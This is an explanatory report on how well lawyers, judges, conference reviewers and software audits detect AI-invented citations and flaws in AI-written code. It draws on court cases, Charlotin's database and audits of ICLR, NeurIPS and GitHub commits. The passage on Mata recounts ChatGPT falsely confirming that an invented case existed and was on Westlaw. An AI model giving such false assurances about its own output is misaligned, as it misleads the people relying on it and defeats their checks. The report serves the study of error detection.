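Judges also sometimes miss invented citations. US trial judges often ask the winning side to draft the order and then sign it, so a lawyer's fabricated citation can become part of the ruling. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), a divorce case, the Georgia Court of Appeals threw out a trial court's order that relied on nonexistent cases and that the husband's lawyer appeared to have drafted. In *Payne v. State* (May 2026), the Georgia Supreme Court dealt with invented citations in another trial court's order. In April 2026, a court annulled an arbitration award in Quebec because the award relied on invented authorities.

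An error in a ruling is more dangerous than one in a brief because later lawyers and judges have good reason to trust rulings. Even a ruling that exposes a fake case may reprint its name and citation, and a hurried reader could mistake the case for a real one. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) discusses how the two main commercial databases, Westlaw and Lexis, now mark such citations.

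### Failing to look and failing to see

In most of the experiments described earlier, participants examined a program or a text and missed the error, whereas most of the lawyers in these cases never looked up the citations. We can infer little about their legal skill from this, since a first-year law student with a database could have discovered that *Booth v. Allstate* did not exist. Wilner remarks that the invented material was not far off in describing the law, so even an expert in insurance disputes might have read the brief closely without becoming suspicious.

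Schwartz did look for *Varghese*, but when he couldn't find it, he supposed that the decision might be unpublished or difficult to access. "I just never thought it could be made up", he testified. His explanation had some basis, since his research service covered few federal cases and would miss some real decisions. But he also knew of free websites where he could enter a citation and read the decision. Castel accepted that Schwartz had been wrong about ChatGPT at first, but did not believe that he was still unaware of the problem after reading Avianca's reply and the court's orders.

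A check also has to use an independent source. Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case, and it replied that the case existed and was available on Westlaw. Mixon's *Four AIs, 21 fabrications, one $10,000 sanction* reports that the lawyer in *Noland* used ChatGPT to improve his brief, then ran it through Claude, Gemini and Grok. The brief still contained the 21 fabricated quotations when he filed it, and he had never compared the quotations with the decisions.

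The skill needed to check a citation depends on what is wrong with it. To find out whether a case exists, a lawyer only has to look up its citation. That won't expose a false quotation from a real case, so the lawyer also has to open the decision and search for the quoted words. To find out whether a real case supports the argument, the lawyer has to read and understand it. One brief can contain all three problems. The brief in *Noland*, for example, cited *Peake v. Underwood* as a warning against filing a second motion without new facts. The decision concerns penalties for a frivolous filing, not second motions, so a lawyer who only skimmed it for the word "sanctions" might have missed the error.

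Missing errors while checking may become a larger problem than not checking. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, observed that fabrications are now often false quotations or false statements of law. If models invent fewer cases outright, looking up whether a case exists will expose a smaller share of their errors. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* reports that newer models tend to cite more cases in each document, so there may also be more citations to check.

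In *Mata*, Castel's findings centre on Schwartz's misplaced faith in ChatGPT and LoDuca's trust in a colleague. In *Lacey*, Wilner's findings centre on lawyers who passed on research without asking where it came from. Neither judge attributed the failures to a lack of time, and Schwartz had asked for and received an extra month to respond to Avianca. Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, drawing on a news article about lawyers' use of AI, points to heavy caseloads, too little support, and illness or family duties as possible reasons for unchecked citations.

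Time pressure could still matter in many other cases, especially for lawyers who work alone, but checking whether a cited decision exists is quick. At two minutes each, looking up all 27 citations in the *Lacey* brief would have taken less than an hour. Reading 27 decisions to see whether they support the argument takes far longer, so lack of time better explains missing a misused case than missing an invented one.

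### Charlotin's database

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, began collecting these rulings in April 2025. His database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, includes cases in which a court or tribunal discussed the use of AI in more than passing and found or implied that someone relied on invented material. An accusation from the opposing party is not normally enough, though Charlotin includes some decisions in which the use of AI was never confirmed. The database doesn't cover fake citations that no court wrote about.

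The list of hallucinations in legal filings contained 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026 and 2,184 on 10 October. By 23 November it had grown to 2,334, as Robert (2026) reports in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, downloaded the list in October and found that only 116 of 587 US entries involving lawyers recorded a professional sanction. Others recorded warnings or orders to explain what had happened.

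People who represent themselves outnumber lawyers in these records. Of the 1,492 US entries in October, Vaquill counted 885 (59%) involving self-represented people and 587 (39%) involving lawyers. A barrister's separate UK list reached 100 entries in October 2026. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) provisionally classifies 64% of these as involving people without lawyers and 18% as involving lawyers or their firms. The rest are mixed or unclear. The list also includes suspected and disputed incidents.

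Lee warns that such figures don't compare the error rates of lawyers and self-represented people. Self-represented people may use AI more, check it less, or face more suspicion from judges. Lee quotes a call for "extreme caution" with precedents they cite. A court that follows this advice will catch more invented cases in their filings than in lawyers' briefs, even if both groups cite invented cases equally often.

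The number of new cases rose steeply through 2025. Vaquill counted 14 US entries involving lawyers in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in the first nine and a half months of 2026. More recently, new cases seem to have become less frequent. Robert gives worldwide totals of 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools.

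Part of the decline may disappear as he finds more rulings. The database grew by 150 cases between 10 October and 23 November but contained only 117 from the fourth quarter so far, so at least 33 of the additions must have belonged to earlier quarters. The totals for recent months are probably incomplete, and the latest will be the most incomplete.

### Which lawyers appear

Pfefferkorn, a researcher at Stanford, analysed 114 US cases that were in the database on 9 October 2025 and involved lawyers. She looked up the size of each firm. Some cases involved more than one firm or government office, so the table covers 129 in total.

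| Size of firm | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One lawyer | 65 | 50% |
| 2 to 25 lawyers | 51 | 40% |
| 26 to 1,000 lawyers | 9 | 7% |
| More than 1,000 lawyers | 2 | 2% |
| Government | 2 | 2% |

Lawyers in small firms may have fewer colleagues to check their work and less access to expensive databases. But many US lawyers work alone or in small firms, and Pfefferkorn does not compare her figures with the makeup of the profession or the number of briefs each group files. The table therefore can't show how much more likely a small firm is to file an invented case. Large firms filed them too. One of the two largest firms in the sample was the second firm in *Lacey*, where more people handled the work but no one checked it.

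Plaintiffs' lawyers filed the material in 56% of the cases and defendants' lawyers in 31%. The remaining cases, such as bankruptcy and family matters, did not fit this division. These figures also lack a comparison with how often each side used AI.

Only 34 of the 114 cases identified the AI tool. ChatGPT appeared in 18 of these, Westlaw's AI tools in six, and Claude in five. ChatGPT's lead may reflect its popularity. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues that found invented or false material in 17% to 33% of answers from leading legal research tools. Lawyers may be less inclined to check these tools' answers because the same companies provide the databases of real cases.

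### Why the records give no detection rate

Charlotin's database counts errors that someone caught. It contains no correct briefs and no briefs with errors that everyone missed, so nobody can use it to calculate the share of errors that lawyers or judges detect. Let N be the number of filings that people draft with AI, and e the share of those drafts that contain invented material. Let D₁ be the share of these errors that the drafting side removes before filing, D₂ the share of the remaining ones that an opponent or the court catches, and r the share of those that lead to a ruling which Charlotin finds. Then

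recorded cases = N × e × (1 − D₁) × D₂ × r

The number of invented citations in court records rises if people use AI more or if AI invents citations more often. It also rises if opponents and courts check citations better, but falls if the lawyers who wrote the briefs do.

Suppose 500 filings drafted with AI contain an invented case, and the drafters catch 80% of them. The other 100 reach a court. If opponents and courts catch half of those, and every catch leads to a recorded ruling, the database gains 50 entries. That count could fall to 25 because drafters improved and caught 90%, so that only 50 faulty filings reached a court and 25 went unnoticed. It could also fall to 25 because opponents and courts became less watchful and caught only a quarter of the original 100, leaving 75 unnoticed. The decline in 2026 could reflect either change, or the better models that Charlotin credits.

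Even among briefs filed in court, the database probably overrepresents those with many invented citations. If nine of a brief's 27 citations are false, as in *Lacey*, a judge who looks up three at random has a 72% chance of finding at least one of the false ones. If only one of the 27 is false, the chance is 11%.

Courts also leave out less clear-cut errors. In *Whiting v. City of Athens, Tenn.* (2026), the Sixth Circuit, another federal appeals court, counted only clear fakes and misrepresentations, and said it would have found far more misstatements if it had included typos and arguable errors.

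*AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, from the legal software company Clio, compares about 955 known US cases with the roughly 40 million lawsuits filed since the start of 2023, a rate of about one in 41,000. Charlotin himself thinks there are not many cases "all things considered". But a large share of those 40 million lawsuits may have involved no AI, and many end without anyone writing a legal argument. Clio acknowledges that the 955 also exclude any cases that opponents and judges missed. The ratio gives some indication of how often courts report the problem, but not of how well anyone checks for it.

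To estimate a detection rate, researchers would have to check the citations in a sample of unchallenged filings, as some audits have begun to do. Even a complete audit of court filings would show only the inventions that drafters failed to catch, because those that lawyers removed before filing leave no public record.

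## Audits of filed, published and deployed work

Auditors who re-check work that other people have already passed can find unreported errors, which don't appear in court records. These audits measure the share of passed work that still contains an error. Like the share of finished code that is insecure, this isn't a detection rate.

### Court documents

Elliott Ash (2026), in *What A Court Doc Audit Reveals About Erroneous Filings*, asks what a careful audit of a thousand recent court documents would find. A Canadian audit gives a partial answer. Mach (2026), in *Organization’s audit of Federal Court decisions finds dozens of inaccurate citations*, reports that a team at Courtready.ca, which provides legal research tools, analysed nearly 2,500 Federal Court decisions published between January 2025 and August 2026. The team found an incorrect neutral citation, the code that a court assigns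 to each ruling, in 38 decisions (about 1.5%). The chief justice said the court would review them.

A wrong code may be an ordinary typing error, so the 38 cases are not evidence that judges used AI. The figure also covers only wrong codes, so it would miss a decision that gave the right code for an earlier ruling but misdescribed the ruling.

*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) divides citation errors into five types, based on filings that courts had discussed. The table orders them by how much a checker has to look up. The examples come from real filings, except for the wrong page number, which the researchers introduced themselves.

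| Error | Example | What the checker has to do |
|---|---|---|
| The case does not exist | *Graham v. Nyquist* (1974) | Look up the citation |
| The name and the citation belong to different cases | A citation for *Tinch v. Video Industrial Services* that leads to *Dolberry v. Jakob* | Compare the name with the database entry |
| The quotation is false | Words about courts' power "to police themselves", attributed to *Chambers v. NASCO* | Search the text of the decision |
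| The page number is wrong | Page 511 instead of 514 | Find the passage in a copy with official page numbers |
| The decision does not support the claim | *Blackwell v. Eskin*, cited for a rule about defamation that it does not contain | Read and understand the decision |

The errors that are easiest to detect are different for software, which can read a decision in seconds but may lack access to the official pages. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson planted errors in excerpts from legal briefs and tested whether GPT-5 could find them using search tools. GPT-5 found 95.2% of the false quotations and 83.2% of the misrepresented decisions, but only 52.8% of the wrong page numbers. Free databases often omit the page numbers that commercial publishers use. Nobody has tested people on the same excerpts, so there is no human detection rate for comparison.

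### How often the drafts are wrong

Liu, Stammbach and Henderson also measured how often AI systems invent citations. They gave 92 requests for legal documents to eight models that had each been the default in the free version of ChatGPT, and checked more than 8,000 citations in the documents. The early GPT-3.5 models invented about 25% of their citations. The rate fell to 1.23% for the best version of GPT-4o, from mid-2024, but was 6.57% for GPT-5.1, the newest of the eight.

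These rates cover only the first two types in the table, so a citation to a real case counts as correct even if the case doesn't support the argument. Newer models also cited less famous cases, which a lawyer is less likely to recognise and so has to look up.

If each citation were equally likely to be invented, a brief with 20 citations would have a 22% chance of containing at least one invented case at a rate of 1.23%, and a 74% chance at 6.57%. At the lower rate, a lawyer would look up about 80 citations for each invented case. Someone who has found nothing wrong in the first 50 may well decide the rest aren't worth checking.

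Liu, Stammbach and Henderson also argue that the number of filings with invented citations is growing steadily. But their chart shows a cumulative total, which can't fall. Charlotin's quarterly counts of new cases fell during 2026, although they may be incomplete.

### Mistakes from before chatbots

The researchers built their test from 245 briefs that lawyers had filed in federal appeals courts between 2012 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The AI checker found the errors the researchers had planted, as well as more than ten citation errors that the lawyers had made themselves. Those errors were still in the briefs when they went to opponents and judges.

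The researchers found these errors by accident while testing excerpts, so the number doesn't give an error rate for old briefs. A judge's clerk may also have noticed some of them at the time and found the right page. Still, an auditor who finds a wrong citation in a new brief can't assume that AI produced it. The researchers note that even made-up citations are older than chatbots, and point to a 2009 case in which a court discussed one.

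### Invented references at AI conferences

AI researchers should be more aware than most people that language models invent references. GPTZero, a Canadian company that sells software for detecting AI-written text and invented references, audited papers from two leading AI conferences. *GPTZero finds over 50 new hallucinations in ICLR 2026 submissions* (Esau, Shmatko and colleagues) covered papers still under review. *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers* (Shmatko, Adam and colleagues), published a month later, covered papers that had been accepted.

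| | ICLR 2026 | NeurIPS 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers scanned | 300 of about 20,000 submissions | 4,841 of 5,290 accepted papers |
| Papers with a confirmed invented reference | 50 (17%) | 51 or 53 (1.1%) |
| Reviewers per paper | 3 to 5 | At least 3 |
| Who confirmed the findings | GPTZero | GPTZero |

The NeurIPS page gives both 51 and 53 as the number of papers. It lists 100 invented references, 13 of them in a single paper.

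The two audits don't establish that reviewers caught most of the invented references between submission and acceptance, because they cover different conferences and GPTZero doesn't explain how it chose the 300 ICLR papers. Reviewers can also reject a paper without noticing its invented references. Only four of the 50 ICLR papers had an average rating of 6 or more out of 10, and the median was 3, so most would probably have been rejected for other reasons.

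The NeurIPS audit can't provide a detection rate for reviewers either, because it covers only accepted papers. The ICLR papers were still under review, so somebody could read the reviews and count how many mentioned the invented references. Esau and colleagues say most reviewers missed them but don't give a count.

### Did the reviewers look?

Reviewers could have spotted some of the invented references in accepted NeurIPS papers without looking anything up. One listed its authors as "Firstname Lastname and Others". Another gave a preprint number that ended in "XXXX", where the model had left a blank. The reviewers probably didn't read the reference list, although some may have seen the problem and thought it too minor to mention.

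The NeurIPS board said in a statement to Goldman (2026), in *NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*, that the conference had told its reviewers to flag hallucinations. A similar instruction raised detection several-fold in the code review experiments by Braz and colleagues. But those developers had one short file to read, while a conference reviewer has a whole paper to judge and dozens of references to look up. In a survey reported in *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), 76.7% of reviewers said they did not check references thoroughly, and 41.5% of authors admitted to copying reference entries without checking them.

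*Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) argues instead that reviewers miss these references because each one combines several kinds of fault, such as a plausible title with a link to an unrelated paper. Ansari classified the 100 NeurIPS references using GPTZero's notes and found several kinds of fault in every one. He judged 66 to be complete inventions and 27 to be mixtures of real and false details. A link to a real paper could mislead a reviewer who clicks it, but not one who never does, and Ansari did not study what reviewers did with the references.

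Authors who cite an invented reference may still have had a real source. The NeurIPS board suggested that some authors had given a language model a partial description of a real paper and asked it to format the reference. At least one paper, "AutoSciDACT", fits this explanation. After GPTZero published its list, the paper's authors said that a mistake had occurred in generating one reference, and supplied the correct one. Its first author and part of its title resembled the invented version, but a reader could not have found the source from that version.

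### The checking tool makes mistakes too

Auditors can't look up millions of references by hand, so they use software to pick out suspicious ones. In the ICLR audit, GPTZero's tool flagged 90 papers, and people confirmed an invented reference in 50 of them. The other 40 had references that the tool couldn't find online but people didn't judge to be AI inventions.

Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tested five other tools on 104 references they had checked by hand, of which 33 had problems and 71 were sound. The rates below are calculated from their counts.

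| Tool | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 97% | 51% |
| CheckIfExist | 94% | 48% |
| Hallucinator | 88% | 39% |
| HalRef | 73% | 75% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 55% | 28% |

In a paper with 50 references, one of them invented, RefChecker would almost certainly flag the invented one, but also about 25 sound ones. HalRef did no better than guessing, though its developer designed it for papers in one conference format. The test was small, and most of the faulty references were in a single document, so the exact rates may not hold elsewhere. The tools made errors when text was badly extracted or the databases they searched had gaps.

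Legal databases have the same gaps. In the experiment by Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 132 real citations were missing from CourtListener, a free collection of US court decisions. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of these as invented. GPT-5 flagged 25.0%, and often avoided the mistake by searching elsewhere. An auditor who relied on Gemini would wrongly accuse many lawyers of inventing cases.

People can remove the false alarms, but this takes a lot of work. Xu and colleagues ran their own tool on 2.2 million references in 56,381 papers on AI and computer security. It flagged 2,530 references, and 16 people spent about a month checking them. They confirmed that 739, or 29%, were invalid.

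People check only the references that the tool flags, so they don't catch the errors it misses. Xu and colleagues' tool compares only titles, so it passes a reference that has a real title but invented authors. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of research on computing education, found 17 hybrid references, which combined a real title with false details. Many other suspicious-looking references turned out to be valid variants, mismatches in a publisher's records or probable human errors.

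*A Retrospective on the ICLR 2026 Review Process* describes how the conference's organisers used software to look for invented references in submissions, then had at least three people examine each flagged paper. The software had a "significant false positive rate". For instance, it flagged papers whose authors had translated foreign titles into English. This suggests that the result of such an audit depends on the method. The organisers rejected every paper with a confirmed invented reference, but they don't say how many there were.

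They rejected 779 of 19,525 submissions (4%) for breaking rules of any kind, far below the 17% in GPTZero's sample. GPTZero may have picked an unusual set of papers or used a looser definition, and authors withdrew another 5,042 papers, some of which may have had invented references. GPTZero also has a commercial interest in finding errors, since it sells the tool. ICLR has hired it to check future submissions, according to Goldman.

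### Separating AI's mistakes from people's

Auditors can estimate AI's contribution by comparing recent work with older work. Xu and colleagues found invalid references in 1.61% of papers from 2025, compared with an average of 0.89% for 2020 to 2024. If the earlier average reflects only human error, such error would account for more than half of the affected papers in 2025. But ChatGPT came out in late 2022, so the earlier average probably includes some references invented by AI, and the human share may be smaller.

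Other audits found a much steeper rise. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) counted papers with invented references at language technology conferences run by the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). It found 20 in 2024 (about 0.28% of papers) and 275 in 2025 (2.59%). Organisers have since started checking. Badalova and Mayr report that final checks for the ACL's 2026 conference found citations to nonexistent work in more than 100 already accepted papers.

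In medicine, Topaz and colleagues audited about 2.5 million papers and reported the results in *The Lancet*. According to Badalova and Mayr's summary, one paper in 2,828 had a fabricated reference in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in early 2026. Human carelessness alone is unlikely to explain this tenfold rise. But Topaz and colleagues don't claim that a language model produced every fabricated reference, and they mention companies that sell fake papers as another possible source.

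Such a rise can occur without reviewers becoming less careful. If reviewers never looked up references, they missed invented ones just as reliably in 2020, when these were rarer, and language models would have exposed this existing gap in checking.

### A consulting report

According to Ansari, Deloitte had to refund A$98,000 in 2025 over a report for the Australian government that contained AI-invented references. GPTZero ran its checker on the 234-page report and found problems with more than 30 of the 141 citations. It classified 19 of the 141, or 13%, as invented.

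GPTZero chose a report that was already notorious, so the 13% can't be generalized to other consulting reports. The count also doesn't show whether anyone at Deloitte or in the government looked up any of the references before the report was accepted. The case does show that invented references can get into expensive professional work, even when the client has good reason to want it right.

### Flaws that stay in AI-written code

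Software projects keep a history of every change, so auditors can trace a flaw from the day it appeared. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) examined 302,579 commits, or saved sets of changes, that five AI coding tools wrote or helped write. The commits came from 6,299 public projects on GitHub, a website for sharing code. The researchers ran automatic code checkers on each file before and after the change. They attributed a problem to the commit if it was new and on a line the commit had changed.

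About 9% of the commits introduced at least one problem. Of the 464,900 problems that the researchers could track, 22.7% were still in the latest version of the project. The 22.7% figure does not measure the share of AI errors that reviewers missed.

Most of the problems (89.3%) were "code smells", such as unused variables, which make a program harder to maintain but may never cause a failure. A reviewer might notice one and leave it. Another 6.0% were errors that could make the program fail, and 4.7% were possible security flaws. Two of the researchers inspected a sample of 99 problems and judged about 14% to be false alarms.

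The study also didn't record whether anyone had reviewed the commits. In one project, Claude made 3,957 commits and added nearly 500,000 lines within a few weeks. Liu, Widyasari and colleagues think people are unlikely to thoroughly review all the code written at that pace. If nobody read a change, we can't use its surviving flaws to measure how well people detect errors.

A flaw that disappeared wasn't necessarily detected. The researchers counted it as gone even if developers had deleted or rewritten the file for other reasons. Sometimes software, rather than a person, found the flaw. In the ArchiveBox project, Claude Code wrote code that silently ignored any error when loading a file. The developers fixed it within hours, and according to its title, the fix addressed comments from "cubic-dev-ai", which appears to be an automated reviewer.

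Individual cases are more informative than the overall percentage. In Intel's *librealsense*, GitHub Copilot replaced a number with a named constant but never defined the constant, so the program failed at that line. A maintainer fixed it three weeks later. In *firecrawl*, the tool Devin passed a variable named "cache" that didn't exist, and the fix came 42 days later. Both errors were visible in the code, and running the affected lines would have exposed them. Whoever accepted the changes evidently hadn't tested those lines or hadn't acted on the result.

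Of the flaws introduced more than nine months earlier, 22.8% were still there, compared with 21.3% of those less than three months old. If people kept finding flaws as time passed, a smaller share of the older ones should remain. Developers may fix most flaws soon after they appear and rarely return to the rest. This is only weak evidence, because the older and newer flaws may come from different kinds of project.

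Liu, Widyasari and colleagues did not compare the AI commits with human ones, because developers often use AI without leaving a trace. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) does compare the two. Developers later undid 1.1% of Claude Code's commits, a rate 32% lower than for human commits. For all three coding agents studied, bug fixes also followed AI commits to the same file less often than expected by chance.

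This is some evidence that AI-written changes are no worse than human ones, although people may give AI the easier tasks. But developers undo a change only after somebody notices a problem. They would undo 1.1% of Claude Code's commits if 2.2% had serious faults and they noticed half of them, or if 5.5% had serious faults and they noticed a fifth.
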